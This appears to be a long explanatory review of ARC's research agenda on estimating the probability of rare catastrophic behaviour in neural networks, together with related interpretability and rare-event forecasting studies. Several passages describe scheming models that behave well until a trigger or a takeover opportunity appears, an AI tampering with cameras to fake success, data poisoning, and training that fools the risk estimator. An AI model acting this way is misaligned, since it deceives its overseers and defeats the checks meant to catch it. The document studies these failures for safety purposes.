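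Matolcsi, whose objections ARC recommends to readers, gave an example of the difficulty. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property turns up twice. If the three are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But if one in a hundred of the extremely untrue prompts is also extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, the probability is 2 in a million, which is 250,000 times higher. The sample would probably not reveal this link. Because the link comes from how people write, an analysis of the network can't find it unless training has built it into the parameters.

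In 2025, ARC held that the estimate needs to reflect only what the model itself has learned about such links. Matolcsi thought this reasonable for a scheming model, one that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity, because such a model has to form some expectation of when the opportunity will come. He thought it much less useful for accidents, because a model that misbehaves in response to certain prompts may have learned nothing about how often users will send them.

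In his 2026 account, Winer allows G to learn facts about the data from samples, such as how often people ask for help with homework, because nobody can deduce them from first principles. He does not allow G to learn about the network in the same way, because training may have shaped the network to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so.

In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve whose width is known but whose centre is not. The estimator uses T sampled inputs to estimate the centre, then calculates the network's mean output over the whole curve. Its squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, as it does when a tester averages the network's outputs on all T inputs, but is smaller by a constant factor. The method works because somebody knew in advance that the inputs followed a bell curve. For real text, people would have to choose a much richer family of distributions,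 such as those that a generative network can produce. The generative network would then need explaining too, because it has to learn from real data. According to Winer, ARC has spent very little time on these questions, although they have become much more concrete.

Winer notes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples in the data. This exception may be large for a deployed model, since some users look for inputs that make it misbehave and some of its input text comes from other AI systems. Somebody who understands where the data come from has to decide which sources to trust.

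The choice of distribution can also hide a catastrophe. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Testers who can't factor the number can only use distributions in which the factors almost never appear. Even an exactly correct estimate of the risk on such a distribution would be negligible. A tester who understood that the model checks for the factors could ask how it would behave if the check succeeded. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but had not proposed a solution.

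### Facts that need no explanation

Matolcsi's biggest fear about ARC's search for explanations was that explaining a network trained on real data might also require explaining the world that produced the data. For example, GPT-2 tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 election and the history that led to it, none of which is inside the network. ARC calls such a pattern in the data an empirical regularity, and an explanation of the network can take it as given.

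Suppose a model passes every test of good behaviour. If the search could record this as one more empirical regularity, π would account for the test results perfectly without showing whether the model was pretending. ARC therefore needs a rule that leaves "Obama" unexplained but requires an explanation for good behaviour. Matolcsi saw that ARC kept putting off its hardest questions until it had dealt with this one, on which it was making no real progress. One ARC researcher at first hoped to avoid the question, but agreed after discussion that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

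In 2026, somebody "back at ARC", evidently Christiano, replied to Matolcsi. He explained that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat even some facts about pure computation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, as regularities that need no explanation. That was alarming because a model's honesty might then need no explanation either. ARC now intends to explain computation in full, and to learn only facts about the data from observation.

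Christiano would decide which facts about the data to accept by preferring simple ones, without drawing a sharp line. A tiny part of a model's parameters is enough to represent the link between "Barack" and "Obama", but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano thinks no reasonable learning system would explain the model's good record by supposing that the world only supplies inputs on which it behaves well, because that hypothesis is too complicated.

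Whether the hypothesis is complicated depends on the language used to state it. The estimator already has the network's parameters, so if statements about the data could refer to them, "the world supplies only inputs on which this network behaves well" would be short. The designers would have to rule this out, which they could do only if they understood the scoring rule well enough to see the loophole. Ruling it out may get harder as AI-written text makes up more of the data, because facts about the data will then partly be facts about models.

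Christiano is fairly confident that ARC can make this work, but it isn't the main focus of the research. ARC plans to test the idea once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, where every fact about the inputs is known. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC can't yet produce such explanations "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the tiny models in *AlgZoo* would be a huge milestone.

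### Deciding what to explain

In the plan Matolcsi described, a score would determine how the explainer E spends its limited computing budget. The score would have to avoid rewarding E for breaking "Obama" into smaller parts. It would also have to reward E for breaking "the model behaves nicely in tests" into smaller claims, such as that the model wants power and that pretending to be nice will help it get power, if that is how the model really works. Matolcsi illustrated this capacity allocation problem with the theory of gravity.

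Telling E to ignore facts about the outside world would not solve the problem. Such facts may be impossible to separate from the rest of the model's thinking, and some need explaining. For example, to know how likely a model is to see its signal for a coup, developers must explain what it has learned about its future inputs. The model's own psychology, like people's, could also pose endless puzzles unrelated to safety. ARC considered working backwards from the catastrophe detector to the parts of the model that affect its output, but had no method for doing so.

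A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that gradient descent already solves a problem like this. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general principle. It learns this by reducing its prediction error. A score that worked in parallel with training might treat as basic only the facts that the network itself treats as basic. Matolcsi disagreed, replying that training needs to find only what improves the model's performance, whereas E has to explain scheming even where it makes no difference to performance, without wasting effort on all the other things that make no difference.

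Christiano's 2026 reply removes most of the choice by having E record all the structure that training puts into the network. Because space is limited, E must still select among facts about the data. The rule is to learn whatever helps predict the network's training loss, the score that gradient descent is designed to lower. Since the model learned about the world by lowering that loss, Christiano expects the rule to capture at least everything the model could have learned. He grants that this makes the earlier steps of the plan more ambitious.

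Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that any single score can suit every purpose. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision", and add that somebody also has to choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants rough control over a model needs a different explanation from someone who wants a guarantee.

The argument also applies to ARC's standard. The matching sampling principle measures average squared error over randomly drawn questions, so someone has to decide how to draw the questions and how much each error matters. Unlike π, a scoring rule is short enough for people to read, and E will prioritize whatever the rule rewards.

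### Explanations that appeal to goals

People often explain events by what somebody wanted. Matolcsi calls such explanations teleological and argues that no other kind would be concise in a world full of agents. He expects food on the shelves of his local shop because the staff are fairly competent and stocking shelves is their job, though he doesn't know where the food comes from or how it gets there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude teleological explanations from mechanistic interpretability, which by their definition must trace causes step by step without gaps.

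ARC can't easily exclude explanations that appeal to a system's goals, because it wants to predict what happens in the world as well as inside the network. In one of its standard examples, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through cameras. Somebody might explain the pictures by saying that the system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. This predicts the pictures equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. An explanation that relies too heavily on goals therefore misses the difference that matters, and Matolcsi never learned how much reliance on goals ARC would allow.

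The plan to explain a network's computation in full does not need to refer to goals inside the network. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the word "trying" will never appear in the system's output. If a chess program deliberately played badly in certain positions, the estimator G would give a lower chance of winning from them, because the explanation π would include the mechanisms through which trying affects the result. The developer would see the lower number but would have to ask further questions to find out what caused it.

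Agents outside the network are harder to deal with. Matolcsi asked what happens if the system guarding the vault designs another AI or hires people. Christiano replied that an aligned system might fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC can only offer it the same methods it offers human researchers. He accepts the risk from new AI systems, but his reply doesn't settle how an explanation should treat the people the system hires. The explanation would presumably have to include learned facts about them, such as that staff usually follow instructions. Past data may strongly support that fact without showing whether staff would follow instructions from a far more capable AI.

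### What counts as a catastrophe

An estimate also needs a definition of the event. Matolcsi pointed out that building the detector from a slow, trusted model tacitly assumes that a model people can trust for a short task stays trustworthy when many copies of it debate for a very long time. He recalled only a vague proposal for checking this. ARC mostly used the detector as an intermediate step and hoped not to need a reliable one later.

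Christiano has suggested asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. He expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. The question is easier to define than one about catastrophe, because people have a clearer idea of what an investigation is, but it fails if the takeover leaves nothing for an investigator to notice. Developers could instead ask about a much more thorough investigation, in which people shut down every AI system at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what alignment needs, though the method would still be "far from bulletproof".

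To go further, the definition would have to refer to what causes people's observations. In the vault, it would have to identify the diamond itself as what normally makes the cameras show one. Christiano has some ideas for doing this but admits they are far from complete.

Another participant in that discussion doubted that a network's computation could ever supply the definition. Whether an assistant has acted as its user intended depends on what the user asked for and why, whether the user was mistaken, and who else is affected. The same action can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another. The parameters determine what the network computes, but not which differences between computations matter to people. People can specify a narrower property, such as whether a system read a file without permission, and an estimator might then give strong assurance about it, but they would still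 have to decide which properties to specify.

Another commenter distinguished verification, which checks that a system meets a specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is the right one. The commenter had trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell whether mathematical implications were true. It worked well when the statements were all in one format, but did little better than chance on statements with similar meanings in other formats. The experiment was small and informal, but it shows how a detector can pass its tests by tracking something other than the property it is supposed to detect.

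Winer includes "something to align to" among the ingredients of ARC's plan. This must be a well-defined mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs or states of the world are, though it can be too slow to run in practice. Nobody has reduced morality to a short list of rules, so the best current proposals defer the hard questions, either to the user's future self or to the model's guess about an idealised version of that person. Winer favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves the hardest questions to the user's later judgement.

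Such an AI could do well by improving the world or by persuading the user that the world had improved. Winer regards telling these apart as a technical problem, the same one as in the example of the diamond and the cameras. The feedback would have to come from a judgement that the AI's actions had not influenced. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model to meet this standard, but nobody will be able to test this for years. ARC has spent very little time on the subject recently, and Winer considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. To work on it productively, people need a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the rest of alignment research, and he thinks few have both.

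## Can a search find explanations that pass the test and mislead?

A search for explanations tries many candidates and returns the one that scores best. That explanation may score well because it describes the network correctly, or because the score doesn't reflect its errors. The more candidates the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well despite its errors. An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true.

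### Cherry-picking

Suppose the estimator G has to estimate the sum of 100 unknown terms, each +1 or −1. With no other information, its best guess is 0. The explanation π then truthfully lists the values of 20 terms, all +1. If G adds these and counts each of the other 80 as 0, it returns 20.

Whether 20 is a good estimate depends on how the explainer E chose the terms. If E picked them before looking at their values, G's answer is reasonable. But if E searched all 100 terms for 20 that were +1, the list contains almost no information about the sum, because about 50 of the terms would be +1 anyway. The other 80 terms should include about 30 that are +1 and 50 that are −1, which add up to about −20, so the best estimate of the full sum is still 0. E could just as easily have listed 20 terms that were −1, which would have moved G's answer to −20 without changing the sum.

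This is cherry-picking, or choosing true but unrepresentative facts to move the estimate in one direction. ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones doesn't remove the error, but it does reduce it, since a sampler who took the 20 terms as typical would have answered 100.

The error can be much larger when G multiplies. Suppose 40 links between parts of a network affect the probability of catastrophe. Twenty each double it and 20 each halve it, so their effects cancel out and the probability stays at 10⁻¹⁸. An explanation that lists only the halving links leads to an estimate of about 10⁻²⁴, and one that lists only the doubling links leads to about 10⁻¹². Both explanations are true, but their estimates differ by a factor of about a trillion.

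A proof can't go wrong in this way. From the 20 listed terms alone, a proof could show only that the sum is at least 20 − 80 = −60. This bound is weak, but it holds no matter who chose the terms or why, and adding another true step to the proof can't make the bound false. An estimate is a best guess from the facts supplied so far, so another true fact can make it less accurate.

ARC has known about the problem from the start. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) includes examples in which cherry-picking stops estimators from settling on reasonable values in finite time. In a later overview, ARC still lists cherry-picking as an open problem and says that the way researchers find an explanation must not systematically bias the estimate.

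Counting an explanation's length against it, as ARC's surprise accounting does, offers some protection. Specifying which 20 of the 100 terms are on the list takes about 69 bits, and knowing their values removes only 20 bits of surprise, so the cherry-picked list scores worse than no explanation. The statement "the first 20 terms are all +1" is much shorter and would score well. But surprise accounting is still an informal framework with many details missing, and the protection disappears if the search also rewards something else, such as a low estimate.

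### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

Anyone who knows how E chose the 20 terms can predict that G's answer will probably be too high. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that an estimator should never be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory, where a rational forecaster who expects to raise her estimate tomorrow should raise it today.

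Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so G should estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once G has all 20 digits, it returns the exact answer, 78. The first digit moved the estimate away from the exact answer, but G could not have predicted the direction of the move.

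Christiano and colleagues write G(Y | Π) for G's estimate of a quantity Y, given a set of explanations Π. Their first property, iterated estimation, applies whenever a smaller set Π′ is part of Π:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The left side is G's estimate, given the smaller set, of what it would estimate given the larger one. The equation requires this to equal G's current estimate. For example, if G has been given the digit for √101 but not the one for √102, and its current estimate is 90.5, then its estimate of its next estimate should also be 90.5.

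A related property, error orthogonality, involves a second quantity X. For any sets Π₁ and Π₂ that are both part of Π, it requires

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is G's error on Y, and the second is its estimate of X. If G's estimate of their product were not zero, adding some multiple of its estimate of X would improve its estimate of Y, which should already include that correction.

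The equation can fail if Π₂ contains something that Π lacks. Suppose Π and Π₁ are empty, Π₂ contains the digit for √101, and X is that digit. The outer G estimates the sum at 90.5, while the inner G estimated the sum at 90 and the digit at 4.5. The product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. A better-informed estimator can often detect the error of a less informed one, so this is not a fault in G.

The same digits show that neither property prevents cherry-picking. Nine of the 20 are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. If π lists only those nine, G estimates 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. If π lists only the other eleven, which add up to 18, G estimates 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. Iterated estimation allows both answers because it covers only sets of explanations specified in advance, such as the digits for √101 and √104, and not "whichever digits turn out to be high".

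G could correct for the selection if π also included the rule that E used. If G had the nine digits and knew that they were the only ones that are 5 or higher, it could infer that the other eleven lie between 0 and 4 and average about 2. It would then estimate 60 + 11 × 2 = 82, close to the true 78. Neyman's example of a network chosen as the best of a million works the same way, because E records the selection in π. But G would have to assume that E's account of the selection is accurate.

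Christiano and colleagues found two other difficulties. G could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick, by detecting when a question is about its own future estimate and returning its current one. Both equations also include G's own code, so they don't much help researchers work out what G should return for a simple problem.

They therefore tried replacing the outer G with an average over a known distribution of quantities, a property they call accuracy. Here X is a predictor, meaning something easy to compute that may be informative about Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

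average over Y of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimator f = 3c₂ ignores c₁. Its errors average zero, so it is accurate for the constant predictor X = 1. But its error is 2c₁, and 2c₁ × c₁ averages 2, so it is not c₁-accurate. Adding 2c₁ to f would fix this. Accuracy can therefore expose an estimator that ignores a relevant fact, and unlike the earlier properties, it depends on true values, not on G's estimates of its own output.

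Two test problems showed barriers to this approach. The first was to estimate the average product of several correlated random numbers drawn from bell curves. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the numbers into pairs, about 655 million ways for 20 numbers. Some parts of this sum are quick to calculate and can serve as predictors. Linear regression would combine them into an accurate estimate, but Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating an accurate linear estimate is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The researchers conjecture that no other accurate estimator is practical either. Approximately accurate estimates are practical in some cases, but Christiano and colleagues left the general case open.

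The second problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one picks a number from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the results for every possible choice. Christiano and colleagues started with three simple estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. Regression combines these accurately, but it can give a negative estimate for a table of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural combination avoids this but isn't accurate.

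Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right way to formalise their principle, and they left open what would be. ARC later adopted the matching sampling principle, which limits average error and so would rule out frequent cherry-picking as well as frequent false statements. But the principle doesn't include a method for building an explainer that stays within the limit.

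### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A search can mislead more easily when many different explanations fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how common this is in networks small enough for their explanations to be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

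They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 remaining parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activations. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

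In the second, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms for XOR. XOR can mean "at least one input is 1, but not both", or "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse". Such algorithms always give the same output but have different intermediate steps. The researchers looked for neurons that could represent these steps, and tested each match with interchange interventions. These copy the activations of the chosen neurons from one run into another, to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

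As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network in this experiment had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

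These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also ask whether the problem matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants an explanation only for prediction and control may not care which explanation is true. For those who do care, choosing the simplest isn't enough, because simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments.

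ARC can accept many explanations of one network as long as they all lead to the same estimate. They do for XOR on clean inputs, because there are only four possible inputs and every explanation that passed gives the right output on all four. But tests of a language model cover a tiny share of its possible inputs, so two explanations could agree on every test and disagree about an input that meets all three of the rare conditions for a catastrophe. Which one the search selects would then depend on whatever else its score rewards.

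### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated quantities at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 will appear significant by chance.

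*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and others that are harder to fix. In its demonstration, a simple classifier read the activations of an untrained language model with random parameters and predicted, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive.

Misleading explanations can pass even tests that intervene on the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the maps that researchers use to match a network's activations with the steps of an algorithm. They proved that if there is no limit on how complicated a map can be, some map will perfectly match any network to any algorithm that performs the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

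Sutter and colleagues then tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They trained a neural network to serve as the map. With a complicated enough map, models with random parameters passed 100 percent of the interchange interventions, although they couldn't do the task. When the researchers allowed only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score.

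The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, though, the maps did work on examples held out of training. Allowing only linear maps would avoid the problem, but there is strong evidence that networks store some information in nonlinear ways. Nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be. This is a problem for ARC because an explanation as large as the network has enough room to perform the computation itself, much as π could simply contain the answer.

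In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar control to machine-written descriptions. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on every version to break its activations into features. A language model described a random sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well they helped a model tell which highlighted words had activated the feature.

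In many cases, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. In another control, the researchers replaced the model's representation of each word with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the good scores came partly from the text. A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that word, and a language model can describe that feature correctly.

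Many descriptions of the random models may therefore have been true, but they couldn't have described anything the models had learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. The usual scores didn't capture this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found more in a trained model than in a random one. The results also depend on the network. Small random models scored worse than larger ones, and earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random networks for one-layer language models and for models trained on chess.

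*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every method on randomised versions of a network as well as the real one. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a test at the 5 percent level, because the real network would outscore all of them by luck at most 1 time in 21. Some versions take very little compute to make, such as a network with only one block of layers randomised.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its response to researchers who may prefer to wait for better methods because they think each failure is specific to one tool.

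A random control can rule out an explanation that would fit any network, but it can't distinguish between the thousands that fit the trained XOR network. More data of the same kind won't help, since the rival explanations predict it equally well. Researchers need questions for which the explanations predict different answers, which usually means more carefully targeted interventions. For ARC, the most important of these questions concern inputs that nobody has seen.

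ARC could use a similar control on its own explainer. A random network has no learned structure, so π should be nearly empty, and ARC can already estimate the average output of wide random networks accurately. If E produced a long π for such a network and that π made G's estimate less accurate, researchers would know that E was cherry-picking. They couldn't use this control to detect cherry-picking that happens only on trained networks.

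### Training against the estimate

ARC's plan involves searching for model parameters as well as explanations. Once G returns an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, ARC wants to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Gradient descent could lower the estimate by making the model safer or by making G's estimate wrong.

The three-condition example, with its estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, shows how the second could happen. Suppose training lowers the rate of each condition from one in a million to one in ten million, which cuts the estimate by a factor of 1,000, to 10⁻²¹. Suppose training also makes the three conditions always occur together, and π doesn't record this link. The true probability is now 10⁻⁷, which is 100 billion times higher than before and means about 100 catastrophes a day at a billion queries a day.

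The danger is greatest when the catastrophic behaviour also improves the model's ordinary training score, for example because cheating helps it complete tasks. The estimate itself does not reward a higher risk, but in this case training favours any change that keeps the behaviour and lowers the estimate.

Even choosing between finished networks creates a bias. Suppose developers train 1,000 networks that all have a true risk of one in a billion, and G's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. If the developers release the network with the lowest estimate, they pick the one whose risk G underestimates most. That estimate will usually be more than 1,000 times too low, even if G's errors balance out across all the networks.

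The matching sampling principle would cover only the average error over random training runs, so its guarantee weakens when networks are selected. If developers choose among k runs, the expected squared error for the chosen network can be up to k times the average. Gradient descent searches far more possibilities than a developer can, so this kind of limit soon becomes useless. ARC could instead require the guarantee to hold for a training process that already includes lowering the estimate, but E would then have to explain networks that training had shaped in response to E's own explanations.

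This was one of Matolcsi's worries about low-probability estimation. He wrote that the estimate would have to be a very reliable guide to the risk, or training against it would lead to dangerous "Goodharting". The term comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He still thought the general idea was promising, and he favoured experiments with much simpler tools than the ones ARC has in mind. The estimate could help in practice even if nobody could take the number literally, but it would have to be literally meaningful to guarantee safety in the worst case.

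The search for risky distributions is also biased, but in the opposite direction. It tends to select distributions on which G overestimates the risk, so developers could waste effort training away dangers that don't exist. This is much less harmful than underestimating the risk.

ARC accepts that its plan needs an "adversarially robust estimator", one that stays accurate while training pushes against it. Winer explains why ARC expects this to require watching the training process. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it. If training could scramble a network like this, analyzing the finished parameters would be hopeless in the worst case. E doesn't have to unscramble anything if it records each piece of structure as training adds it.

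In the three-condition example, E would have to detect the changes that made the conditions occur together and add the link to π. G's estimate would then rise to 10⁻⁷, and training could lower it again only by removing the danger itself. Winer's rough idea is that whenever the model learns a new fact, π gains it too, so a harmful plan that depends on something people don't know would still show up in the estimate. He considers it "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is inherently honest.

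For this to work, E has to account for every kind of structure that training can create. If E missed one kind, that might matter only occasionally in ordinary training. But when developers train against the estimate, changes that E misses can lower the estimate without lowering the risk, so training is more likely to produce them.

When Wu and colleagues trained a small student network to reduce a mechanistic estimate of its error, its real error also fell. But their experiment had no explanation that could omit anything and no harmful behaviour that training could preserve.

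## Can an estimate be tested when the event is too rare to observe?

A developer who suspects that training has pushed an estimate below the true risk can check it by sampling if the event happens once in 100,000 runs or, with a large budget, once in a billion. The catastrophes whose probability ARC wants to estimate may be far rarer, and for those the developer has to assume that the estimator stays accurate outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

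### An experiment with known answers

Wu and Hilton built a test with known answers, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. In place of a catastrophe, they chose a particular token (a word or fragment of a word) and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely to come next. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, including one of hexadecimal digits, one of Spanish words, and one of capital letters after the words "He screamed". Each random token was independent of the others, so most inputs were gibberish.

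To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had to estimate these probabilities using about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. Ordinary sampling with that budget would usually produce no instances of a given target token.

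Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input a million times more likely, each appearance counts as a millionth of a case. One method changed the odds of each token separately, while the other accounted for interactions between tokens.

The method closest to ARC's ideas treated two parts of the network's final internal state as independent and recombined them across runs, so 65,536 runs gave about 4.3 billion combinations. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

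Both versions of importance sampling, a standard technique, beat the recombining method, which is the closest to ARC's ideas. The recombining method beat the bell curve, which was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen number. The results were similar on four distributions that Wu and Hilton had set aside until they finalised the methods. Matolcsi called this a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's approach. In October 2025 Hilton still considered black-box methods, which don't rely on a network's internals, to be ahead.

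But the experiment tested ARC's plan only indirectly. The recombining method uses just the last layer and no explanation π, whereas Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

### Grading without the answers

Wu and Hilton graded an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of about 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before grading it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution, using the true probabilities of the other tokens.

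Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not have those true probabilities. The developer could fit the adjustment on common events and apply it to rare ones, but that works only if the method makes the same kind of error at every level of rarity. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the experiment, the errors changed with rarity. The recombining method overestimated most for the rarest tokens, while importance sampling often found no input that produced them and so returned zero.

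They graded the unadjusted estimates with a formula that stays finite when an estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, importance sampling no longer did best. Their new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombining method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombining method beat the new one. The method closest to ARC's ideas looks better under this formula, but partly because it tends to overestimate.

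The new method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a large set of internal states and scores each by how close the target token is to ranking first. At each stage, it discards the lowest-scoring states, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cut-off. If a tenth of the states survive each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. The random changes follow a distribution fitted to the network's ordinary internal states. This distribution fitted extreme states poorly, which led to some severe underestimates on the hexadecimal inputs. The method can also count internal states that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

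Even the "true" probabilities become unreliable at the bottom of the range. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48 percent. Measuring a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ with the same relative error would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ runs.

### Forecasts from smaller samples

Some researchers use milder failures to predict those too rare to observe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of failure over tens of thousands.

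The method starts with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific answer, a single run of the model is enough to calculate even a tiny probability. The method then fits a curve to the ten queries with the highest probabilities in the test, on the assumption that the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴ for the worst of 100,000.

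Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were that close. The method underestimated that query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution instead of its extreme.

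The failures could be large, though. The average error for the most dangerous query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining forecasts were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of more than 3,000.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking forecasts for a real deployment would take millions or billions of queries. They think the method could extrapolate further. They also assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and left open what happens when users change their behaviour or adapt to the model.

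The method depends on danger rising smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. This is plausible for a model that usually refuses a request but occasionally gives in. It is much less plausible for Hilton's 2032 model, whose probability of misbehaving could be close to zero on every query except those containing convincing evidence of the date. In that case, the ten most dangerous queries in the test would provide no information about a query that contained such evidence.

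### Why low estimates are harder to check than high ones

Another line of work estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each question, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the questions.

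The researchers used importance sampling to estimate these rates from fewer responses. They drew the responses from a version of each model whose internal activations they had altered to make it less safe. With 10 to 20 times fewer responses, their estimates mostly agreed with the rates from 10,000 ordinary responses.

That comparison left out every question for which the 10,000 responses contained no harmful answer. This excluded 82 percent of the questions for Olmo-3-7B, the safest model by this measure. The agreement is therefore good evidence about rates above roughly one in 10,000, but the method also produced much lower estimates. For one question about belittling people, it estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹². A tester would need about 200 billion responses to expect one harmful answer.

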